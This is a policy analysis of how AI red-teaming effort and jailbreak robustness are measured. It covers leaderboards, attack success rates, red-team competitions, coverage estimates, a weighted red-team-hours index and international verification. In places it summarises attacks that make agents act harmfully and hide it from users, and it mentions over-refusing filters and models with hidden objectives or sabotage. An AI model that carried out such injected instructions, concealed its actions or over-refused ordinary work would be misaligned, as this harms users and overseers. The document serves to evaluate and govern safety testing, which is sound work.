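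Most rules about results require agreement on how much harm is tolerable. The Minimal Standard avoids this because developers need only match defences that their competitors already use. That makes it easier to adopt, but the same standard applies to a model with little knowledge of biology and to one that could help design a new pathogen. The Minimal Standard provides no way to decide how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to do so.

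FAR.AI's approach avoids relying on developers, who may search lazily when they test their own models. FAR.AI does the searching itself, through the same interface that any paying customer uses, so it doesn't need the developer's permission. A random search costs a few thousand dollars per model, at least for the two weaker ones, so a government could afford to repeat the test on a rival's models to check compliance with an agreement. But anyone who relies on public access can test a model only after its release.

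A developer could also train its filters on the 67 building blocks, and might then pass the test while remaining vulnerable to new attacks. In NIST's tests, AI agents similarly resisted known attacks far better than new ones. FAR.AI's withheld attacks and promised revisions should make it harder to pass this way.

A model could also pass by refusing everything, because all 360 requests are harmful. When the requests were sent without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's interface correctly blocked all of them before the model began to answer. But the leaderboard doesn't measure how many harmless chemistry questions the same filters block. Anthropic's first classifiers might have scored very well on it even though they refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

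The launch post suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models need closer testing, and refer to it in international talks. FAR.AI would gain influence from this, but the first two uses seem sensible for a test this cheap.

FAR.AI's strongest argument for a common minimum is that an attacker refused by one model can try another. This also matters for the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, gives each jailbreak zero to three points on four criteria. FAR.AI's cost figures could help set the score for one of these, ease of discovery. But a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, so a developer with weak safeguards could lower the ratings of jailbreaks for other developers' models.

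### One percent, a hundred times

The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, turns a 1 percent chance of success per attempt into a 63 percent chance over 100 attempts. This assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of getting an answer. If instead one request in a hundred always gets an answer and the other 99 never do, the success rate is 1 percent after one attempt and still 1 percent after 100. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which half the requests have a 2 percent chance of success per attempt and the rest never succeed.

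| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds 1% of the time | Half succeed 2% of the time, half never | One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request would rate all three models as equally safe. But the first has almost no protection against an attacker who keeps trying, while the third either gives him everything he wants on the first attempt or never gives him anything.

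Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in two older Meta models. They varied how randomly the models chose their words and sampled 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at around 20 percent except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and those could then succeed at least once over repeated tries.

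A rule that limits the success rate must therefore also fix the number of attempts. Requiring results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be better still, because how the rate rises shows which kind of model the tester has.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers releases up to November 2026, allows different numbers of attempts in different tests. For help with chemical weapons, it reports a 1.4 percent chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and all requests alike, the chance of at least one break in 100 attempts would be 76 percent. For attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, the tracker allows 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's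 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 41-fold gap. On the same assumptions, the chances for a single attack would be about 0.16 and 17 percent, a gap of about 110-fold.

Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI developers. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model still came last in the test of hidden instructions.

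### When two success rates can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must measure comparable things, and they must measure them accurately.

The study mentioned earlier that used 392 tries fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for an established one, but its own method could use the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the established one got only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival on one treatment against three-year survival on another.

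Accuracy depends first on whether the requests are ones a model should refuse. One of the 160 requests mentioned earlier asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests from the set that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and judged only one a clear violation, so a model that answers the other nine hasn't necessarily failed.

It also depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose the judge recognises a share *r* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *w* of failures as successes. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be

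*ra* + *w*(1 − *a*)

In an example from the paper, two models both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, which is that the judge makes different errors on each model. It recognises 76 percent of successes on the first model and 90 percent on the second, and wrongly counts 16 percent of failures as successes on the first and 30 percent on the second.

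FAR.AI's leaderboard meets the first condition fairly well, because every model faced the same attacks, requests and pass mark. (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with less reasoning in the first round. By Timm and colleagues' account, this generally makes a model easier to break, so it shouldn't have flattered them.)

The judge's errors are a bigger concern. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6 percent of real successes and counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent, the pass mark. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would fail with a score of about 67 percent.

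That may partly explain why no attack counted as universal in biology for any of the four models. The error rates may be lower for the strongest jailbreaks, since they come partly from a sample balanced between apparent successes and failures. Ten attacks also did count as universal in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the biology results are the weakest evidence on the leaderboard that safeguards held.

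The 600 answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models that aren't among the four. The 200 from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no real jailbreaks, so they can't show how many the judge would miss on such models. It's hard to believe that the judge would miss nearly all of them, as it would have to do to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none, but its errors could more easily hide a difference between five and none.

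Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave confident but wrong instructions for a weapon could do badly on the leaderboard even though the instructions wouldn't help anyone build it.

### Hours after automation

Automated testing makes a minimum-hours requirement nearly meaningless. A law that counted person-hours would give almost no credit for the three-hour assessment of Llama Scout described earlier. If it counted the testing program's running time instead, the developer could leave it running for three weeks and report 500 hours and 1.3 million trials.

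Most of the saving seems to come from reducing preparation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes testers who spend weeks writing code to connect attacks with scoring programs, which takes them longer than probing the model. If that is typical, many of the hours in older records were spent on preparation rather than on attacks.

All three authors work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool, so they have an interest in this account. Their case study covers a single model, and the tool succeeded in about 85 percent of attacks, which could be due to weak safeguards as much as to a strong tool. The case study doesn't show that three hours would be enough for Claude Fable 5, and people still have to decide what the tool should probe.

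There is some evidence that automation finds more vulnerabilities as well as working faster. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with human experts, giving each the same number of queries to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the experts found 12. Wei and colleagues designed the automated method themselves and tested it on one fairly small model, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other models.

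Human skill still made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests. On Grok 4.5, the attacks chosen by its one red-teamer were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as random attacks were, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro about 26 times as often. The red-teamer, who was experienced, contributed by deciding what the program should run. Counting hours would record how long those decisions took but not how good they were.

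A rule could still set minimum hours for the work people do, such as devising new attacks and reading answers, and a separate attack budget for the programs. The budget would have to count distinct attacks, since a program can repeat old ones with almost no effort. Timm and colleagues' correction for near-duplicates, which measures how many building blocks two attacks share, shows roughly how to do this. The first of the two teams described earlier, which ran 400 old prompts 25 times each, would then get credit for at most 400 attacks instead of 10,000.

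## Public competitions: who attacks and what they cover

FAR.AI's results suggest that one experienced red-teamer can make a program's attacks far more effective. In public competitions, hundreds or thousands of people attack the same models under the same rules, so the results show how much attackers differ, which one person's results can't. They also show how many of a fixed set of goals a large crowd reaches.

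### Crowdworkers and hackers

In an early large exercise for a 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who made nearly 39,000 attacks on the company's language models. About 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks. Some workers were more effective than others, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as which model they attacked.

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They worked in 50-minute sessions and held about 17,000 conversations, fewer than eight each on average. If everyone took one full session, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, slightly more than testers spent on Anthropic's newest classifiers in 2026. But a 50-minute session is too short to develop an attack that takes an expert seven hours, and adding more people doesn't change that.

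### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan and AISI ran a much more intensive competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by getting a medical clerk's assistant to reveal another patient's records. The agents had simulated tools, and participants didn't know whose model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 900 each. A rule that counted people would rank this competition slightly below DEF CON, even though its participants held over 100 times as many conversations.

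*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which participants planted instructions in emails, code or web pages that an agent would read. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from its user.

| | 2025 agent competition | Follow-up on planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
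| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Goals | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt, by model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Goals reached on the most resistant model | All | 13 of 37 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

(The last-but-one row leaves out four goals from the follow-up's opening round.)

Both competitions made attacks easier than they would be in practice. In the follow-up, attackers could see the whole conversation before they planted their text, and the organisers asked companies to switch off extra filters. The success rates therefore apply to the models, not to the products people use.

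The 62,000 successes in the 2025 competition probably include some mistakes. Automated judges ruled first, and participants could appeal, ultimately to human reviewers at AISI. Nobody appeals a success, so appeals could only raise the total. Zou and colleagues found, for example, that one participant got credit for making an agent speak French, which its rules forbade, when the agent had only repeated a single word that looks much like English.

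The follow-up has become a series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. On its *Latest News* page in October, Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, open to people of all backgrounds.

### How much a few people contributed

In the 2025 competition, the ten highest-ranked participants made 8,955 of the 62,137 successful attacks, or 14 percent, assuming that Gray Swan (2025) counted successes the same way in both figures. They averaged about 900 successes each, while the other participants averaged about 27. Only 161 people won prize money.

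Five of the ten tied at 924 successes, and Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. Because 924 is 21 models multiplied by 44 goals, they had probably achieved nearly everything that counted. If so, a harder competition might have shown an even larger gap between them and the other participants.

In the follow-up, one of the 464 participants produced the attack that worked most widely. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that differed by only a few words. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all by that participant, which worked on 21 of the 41 goals and nine of the 13 models. Without that person, the competition might have missed this attack. The study also found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often they succeeded.

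A tester's number of past successes is a poor guide to skill unless one knows which models the tester attacked. The 44 attacks in the study's sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

A rule could therefore require testers to have broken well-defended models before. Gray Swan and AISI already treat such a record as a qualification, since they offered fast-tracked job interviews to the top ten participants in 2025.

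But competition results are no evidence that a tester can judge whether an answer is dangerous, because a program or a general-purpose judge could check success on most of the goals, such as getting the agent to delete a calendar.

It is hard to find published comparisons of how well domain experts, security specialists and lay people attack the same model when given the same time and instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that attackers in past exercises ranged from people with no stated expertise to licensed professionals, but they didn't vary expertise in their own simulations. *STAR* (2024), a paper on making red-teaming more systematic, argues that attacks often reflect the attackers' own limited experiences, so a team of similar people leaves blind spots. This supports hiring a varied team more clearly than requiring any single qualification.

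### More capable models are not reliably harder to break

AISI found in the 2025 competition that capability explains less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

The follow-up gave almost the same result. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success rates was −0.31 (R² = 0.096), so attacks succeeded slightly less often on more capable models.

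These results don't rule out a stronger relationship, because both come from few models. With 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true correlation could be fairly strong and negative, zero or weakly positive. Dziemian and colleagues describe it as not statistically significant.

A developer's training methods probably affect a model's resistance to attack more than the model's capability does. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, the more capable models were harder to break.

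### What testers are told to look for

A competition's goals limit what it can find. In the 2025 competition, a participant who discovered a serious flaw outside the 44 goals would have earned nothing. Less structured exercises have limits too, because testers still get instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, were told to "make the AI behave badly", and each had to decide what that meant.

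The review by Feffer and colleagues covers 38 manual exercises and 190 automated approaches. It identifies thirteen ways that exercises and their instructions vary, including how long the instructions are, which risks they name, how they define harm, the time limit and the rewards. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same harm can have almost entirely different instructions.

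The simulated attacks by Feffer and colleagues, described earlier, used rewritten instructions from sources including Anthropic's crowdworker study and the 2025 competition. The table shows the attacks' success rates by which harm the instructions named and how precisely they named it.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad description | Intermediate | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
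| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

In the combined results, precise descriptions did better than intermediate ones, but only because of the results for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more precise descriptions had fewer successes. One likely reason is that models have strong safeguards against some specific physical dangers, so they refuse attackers who ask about them directly.

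Texts that included examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, against 14.4 percent for those without. Whether a text contained examples depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from, so the difference could be due to something else about those originals.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions affects results nearly as much as the choice of model. In their analysis, a typical change in the harm named in the instructions multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively. But the main experiment used only five open-weight models. In the follow-up competition, success rates differed 17-fold between models, so the choice of model would probably matter far more in a wider comparison.

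The study had no human testers. One program wrote most of the attacks, and one automated judge scored them. But the main patterns appeared again when Feffer and colleagues used an unnamed frontier model as both the attacker and the target.

Even if the effects on success rates are modest, instructions determine which flaws testers look for. Suppose two developers each log 500 person-hours with equally qualified testers. One tells its testers to look for insults, and the other tells its testers to look for help with weapons. A rule that counts only hours or people would treat these exercises as equivalent, and the first developer could truthfully report that 500 person-hours of red-teaming had found no help with weapons.

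A developer could fix this with little effort by giving the regulator the full instructions along with the hours. If the text itself might help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing it under their thirteen headings instead.

The same record should include the rules on rewards. *STAR* warns that paying for easily identified harms makes testers cluster around them. Most prizes in the 2025 competition rewarded the number or speed of successes, which encourages people to reuse an attack that works. But Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* rules also set aside $10,000 for participants who found harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, and each participant's examples had to be meaningfully different from one another. A developer could apply the same condition to rewards for jailbreaks.

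### Lists and grids

The simplest way to measure coverage is to list the relevant risks and count how many the testers reached. Wei and colleagues score their automated search by the number of threat categories, out of six, in which it finds a flaw. A search could therefore get the top score by finding just one flaw in each. Testers also score lower on a stronger model, because a category with no flaws to find counts the same as one nobody tested. A regulator should therefore count attempts or hours in each category, much as China sets a minimum number of questions per risk.

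A list of risks also doesn't show whether testers tried different methods. *STAR* points out that more attacks don't guarantee better coverage, since many attackers may target the same weakness. A grid addresses this by crossing risks with types of attack, and perhaps with languages.

The follow-up competition provides some support for a grid. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and compared the three most successful against each kind of agent (tool-using, coding and computer-use). Only one strategy made the top three for more than one kind. Testing every strategy on just one kind of agent would therefore be a poor substitute for testing it on all three.

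Grids quickly become too large. Twenty-seven strategies, five risk domains and three languages make 405 combinations. If testers spread 500 hours evenly, each combination gets 74 minutes, while AISI's expert needed over seven hours to break one well-defended system on one subject. A developer could test every combination and still miss most of the difficult flaws. Requiring a brief check of each combination and many more hours on the most dangerous ones would make more sense.

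### The rate of new findings

Testers can also track how often they find new flaws. If they keep reporting the same ones, they have probably found most of what their methods can find.

The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical tool, estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. It divides the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If testers have filed 60 reports and nine flaws were reported only once, the chance is about 9/60, or 15 percent. A rule could require testing to continue until this chance falls below, say, 5 percent.

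The result depends on what counts as a new flaw. In the follow-up competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. Participants often reused a method that had worked before, so this rise does not necessarily mean that the supply of new flaws is endless. The 63 nearly identical attacks could count as 63 flaws, as 21 (one for each goal reached) or as one. A developer that wanted to stop early would choose the broadest definition, since most later reports would then describe flaws it already knew about.

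### Estimating the flaws nobody found

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way to estimate how many flaws remain in software, known in software security as the Lincoln Index. Two teams look for flaws separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how many are left. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

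Suppose team A finds 30 flaws in a model's safeguards, team B finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. Team B has found 12 of team A's 30 flaws, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all flaws, its 24 findings imply a total of 60. In general,

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

The teams have found 42 different flaws (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain. With numbers this small, that total could easily be off by 16 in either direction, but a regulator could still learn from it that the search was far from complete.

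The method assumes that the teams search independently, so that team B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not team A found it. Red-teamers rarely search independently, because they read the same papers and forums, and in a competition they can copy popular strategies. The table shows what happens to the estimate when the model actually has 60 flaws and each team finds the same number as before.

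| | Independent teams | Teams that share methods | Teams that divide up the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by team A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Found by team B | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Found by both | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Different flaws found | 42 | 34 | 51 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 36 | 240 |
| Estimated number still unfound | 18 | 2 | 189 |
| Actual number still unfound | 18 | 26 | 9 |

Teams that share methods find fewer distinct flaws than teams that divide up the work, yet the estimate suggests that the first group has left almost none to find and the second has barely started. A rule based on this estimate would therefore reward a developer for hiring two teams with the same training and penalise one that divided the work between its teams.

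Two further problems are specific to AI models. *Vulnerability Forecasting* notes that the index suits software that isn't changing, whereas some developers patch their safeguards every day. Jailbreaks are also hard to count, because it is unclear which ones should be treated as the same flaw. If every distinct prompt counts as a separate flaw, two teams might never find the same one, and the formula would divide by zero. If all prompts that use the same general strategy count as one flaw, nearly all of the teams' findings overlap and the search looks complete.

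Planting flaws avoids the need for two independent teams. The developer, or preferably an outsider, weakens a test version of the safeguards in ten places, for example by making a filter ignore certain subjects. If the testers find six of the ten, they have probably found somewhat more than half of the comparable natural flaws. This would measure the testers' skill and coverage directly, whatever their qualifications or hours. But the planted flaws would have to be about as hard to find as natural ones, and nobody knows how hard it is to find the flaws that every tester has missed.

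## Weighted red-team hours and how a claimed effort could be checked

A plain total of red-team hours counts an hour from an employee who can inspect a model's weights the same as an hour from a stranger typing into a chat window. Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes an index called Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), in which an hour counts for more if the tester is more independent or has deeper access. A regulator could compare the adjusted total with a required minimum. If the minimum were part of an international agreement, other governments would also need to check that the hours were real.

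### How the index works

For each group of testers, the index multiplies the hours worked (*h*) by a weight for independence (*ι*) and a weight for access (*α*), then adds up the results:

CRTH = Σ *h* × *ι* × *α*

The independence weight is above 0 and at most 1, but Mehta doesn't say how to assign it. The suggested access weights are 1.0 for testers who have the model's weights and internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it (train it further), 0.4 for those who have an interface with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for those who have only the public interface.

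The index is part of a scheme based on Basel III, the international rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The scheme covers models that developers use internally. These are often more capable than released models and subject to fewer rules. A low CRTH total leads to tighter controls, such as limits on the model's network access and tools, slower deployment, and compulsory audits. The controls also depend on two other scores, which estimate how much damage the model could do and how consistently it behaves under attack.

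Mehta's appendix works through a hypothetical research agent that about 400 of a developer's researchers use.

| Testers | Access | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Full internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Contracted outside team | Fine-tuning | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | Interface with raised limits | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
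| Total | | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model that could do this much damage needs at least 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent counts as under-tested. It also falls short on consistency. The developer must restrict the agent's outgoing network connections, stop it from writing to a software pipeline that feeds other systems until an independent audit is complete, and give it no new users or tools. The developer must also commission an independent evaluation, which would raise the CRTH total.

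The developer is 412 weighted hours short. Its own staff would need about 1,370 more hours to close the gap, and the contractor about 840. The national institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access but only 412 with full access. The index therefore encourages developers to give independent testers fuller access, which may be its best feature.

The floor is high compared with some real exercises. Anthropic's first bug bounty took an estimated 4,720 hours, but if its testers had only public access, it would score at most 944. Three fully independent evaluators with full access would score 480 over 20 business days, the period suggested in the EU code and AEF-1.

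### Equal scores, different evidence

Suppose one developer's own staff test a model for 1,000 hours with full access. At an independence weight of 0.3, those hours count as 300 weighted hours. Another developer brings in fully independent testers, who spend 1,500 hours on the public interface. Those hours also count as 300 weighted hours.

The internal team can better determine whether a model would sabotage its developer, because it can examine the model's internal activity and unreleased versions. But it also has a reason to withhold bad findings. The independent team faces the same obstacles as a real outside attacker, so its failure to find a jailbreak would be more convincing evidence about public misuse, though it might never get past an outer filter.

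Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the value of a test depends on how much its result would differ between a safe model and an unsafe one, not on how many attacks succeed. This is a problem for CRTH, which lets a developer make up for a lack of independence with more hours, so that 3,333 internal hours with full access count as much as 1,000 fully independent ones. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an internal team would hide a serious flaw if it found one. Even if the team tested for long enough to be sure of finding the flaw, an unsafe model would still get a clean report half the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean report can at most double the odds that the model is safe, however many hours the team works. A cap on the share of the total that internal hours can supply would fit the evidence better than a weight alone.

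Kaur also compared eight sets of tests with what they would need to prove, and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Mehta's floor depends on how much damage a model could do, but not on how rarely the flaw appears.

The access weights have a similar weakness, because the value of access depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For detecting a developer that reported false outputs, access to the model's inner layers was decisive. For catching lies by language models,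 seeing one inner layer was crucial, but deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lies the auditor hadn't been trained on.

None of these tasks is red-teaming, but the results suggest that no single set of access weights suits every risk. Under Mehta's weights, five hours on the public interface always equal one hour with full internals. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective. A team limited to an interface did not, and might not have done so even with five times as many hours.

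#### The missing term for skill

Mehta writes that the index weights hours by the red-teamers' capability, independence and access, but the formula has no term for capability. A team of beginners would therefore score the same as a team of experts with equal hours, access and independence. Capability may matter more than either of the weights in the formula. The access weights differ by a factor of five at most, while FAR.AI's experienced red-teamer outperformed random attacks by a factor of 12 to 26.

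Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders rather than calibrated constants", and the floor of 1,000 is illustrative too. These choices can change the verdict. If the internal team's independence weight were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the research agent would score 1,008 and pass. The planted flaws suggested earlier could help calibrate the access weights if several teams with different levels of access looked for the same ones.

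### Ways to inflate the score

Relabelling testers is probably the easiest way to cheat. Suppose the developer in Mehta's example moves its internal red team to a new contractor that has no other customers. If the regulator accepts the usual contractor weight of 0.7, the same 1,200 hours count as 840 instead of 360. The total rises to 1,068, and the model passes without any additional testing.

A developer can also inflate its hours by repeating attacks. Mehta wants a pilot to discount time spent on attack routes that other evaluators have already exhausted, but the formula doesn't yet include a discount. The discount should also apply when a team repeats its own work.

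A developer can make the requirements easier to meet by splitting a model into versions. It can count hours spent on an old version towards a new, retrained one. Splitting can also lower the damage score, which is the product of computing power, autonomy and reach. On cautious assumptions, the research agent scores 6.4 × 10^25, and the top tier starts at 5 × 10^25. If the developer split the agent into two versions with half the reach each, both would score 3.2 × 10^25, so neither would have to meet the top tier's floor of 1,000 hours. Mehta's partial answer is to scale the requirements for the most important developers to their overall footprint instead of to a single model.

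Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The Basel rules then set a floor for a bank's own figure at 72.5 percent of a standard one. Mehta proposes standard tables for the damage score, publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. A standard table for independence would also make relabelling harder if it covered ownership and the share of the contractor's income that comes from the developer.

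Mehta adds that a developer can't escape the controls by testing less, because a low CRTH total tightens them. This is true, but it doesn't stop a developer from counting useless hours. Another objection is that ratios and tiers make estimates look rigorous, and so create false assurance. Mehta replies that the scores are measuring tools, which pilot exercises would calibrate and might prove wrong. This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary pilot, but it would be a poor one for a law that took effect before the pilot was finished.

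The floor works to some extent even when developers game it, and this is the best argument for it. A developer that pads its total with internal hours still has to pay for 3,333 of them, about 21 months of one person's time, to reach 1,000 weighted hours. Having paid for that time, it loses little by letting its staff test properly. A developer can't reach the floor with a model nobody has tested unless it forges the records.

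### Checking the claim from another country

Mehta wants each country to recognise the others' systems and to appoint a coordinator who collects developers' reports in a shared format. He assumes that major developers will comply, and leaves the others to measures such as export controls and checks built into hardware. Allies might accept this arrangement, but a rival government would want evidence that the testers worked the claimed hours, had the stated independence and access, and tested the model now in use.

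| Check | What it can prove | Secrets it reveals | What a developer can fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and time records | Who was paid, and for how many hours | Names and prices | Timesheets; hidden ties to a contractor |
| Query logs | What testers tried and how the model answered | Working jailbreaks and dangerous answers | Scripted activity; complete-looking logs with sessions left out |
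| Tamper-evident logging | Nobody changed the log later | Almost none | Entries that were false from the start |
| Matching logs to the model | Testers attacked the model in use | Almost none | The model shown to the inspector |
| Interviews | Testers' accounts agree with the records | Anything staff let slip | Coached answers |
| Repeating a sample of tests | Logged attacks give the logged results | The prompts in the sample | Filler that a script really ran |
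| Resident evaluators | How testing happens day to day | Potentially almost everything | Little that they see, but the developer can keep work out of sight |

#### Records and logs

Contracts and time records are easy to inspect, but they are weak evidence if the developer's government backs the claim, because that government could supply matching tax records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to evade inspectors, including doctoring logs, hiding code, and finishing a model at an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. In the last case, every record at the registered developer could be accurate even though nobody had tested the finished model.

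Query logs are better evidence of what the testers did, but sharing them with a rival government would give it working jailbreaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting an AI system read sensitive data and report only a harmless result, and estimates that this is one to four years away. For red-teaming, the report might include only the number of weighted hours the logs support, such as 1,040, and the share of prompts that were repeats, such as 8 percent.

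Both governments would have to trust the AI system's judgement. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research relied on AI agents for much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

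Tamper-evident logging uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. The logging program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so editing an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to the other government every evening, it can't rewrite the log afterwards without getting caught. A developer that was 500 hours short in the last week before release couldn't backdate two months of invented testing without getting caught, though it could still have written false entries on the day.

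Fingerprints can also link the logs to a model. The developer records a fingerprint of the model's files at each test session, and inspectors later compare it with a fingerprint of the files in use. They also need fingerprints of the filters and the system prompt, since a change to either can affect the safeguards. Any update to the model produces a new fingerprint, so the agreement would have to specify how much a model may change before old hours stop counting. That rule would also limit cheating by splitting a model into versions. The inspectors would have to compute the fingerprint inside the developer's data centre, because outsiders can't see which files are in use.

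#### Interviews and repeated tests

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers interviews feasible within a year and recommends holding them in neutral places, with guarantees for the staff's safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests limiting the questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect secrets. Red-teaming hours fit such a scope well because an inspector can ask testers separately when they worked, what access they had and who paid them, without asking about any jailbreaks. Employees may also reveal a violation by accident.

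Governments could encourage whistleblowers to report violations by offering asylum and reporting channels that withstand state surveillance. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the developer's cooperation, but they would probably need to obtain the records to tell 500 hours of testing from 1,000.

Inspectors could also pick logged sessions at random and rerun the prompts on the developer's premises. If the developer had invented 10 percent of the sessions, and invented sessions always failed to reproduce, a sample of 30 would catch at least one about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). At 2 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. A developer that needed to invent half its hours would almost certainly get caught. Because models' answers vary, inspectors would need either the original random settings or several runs of each prompt. Sessions run by a script would also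 reproduce, so this check can't show that a person spent any time on them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Resident evaluators can watch the testers work, which makes faking hours much harder. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. These earlier dangers are also a reason for Mehta's focus on internal models.

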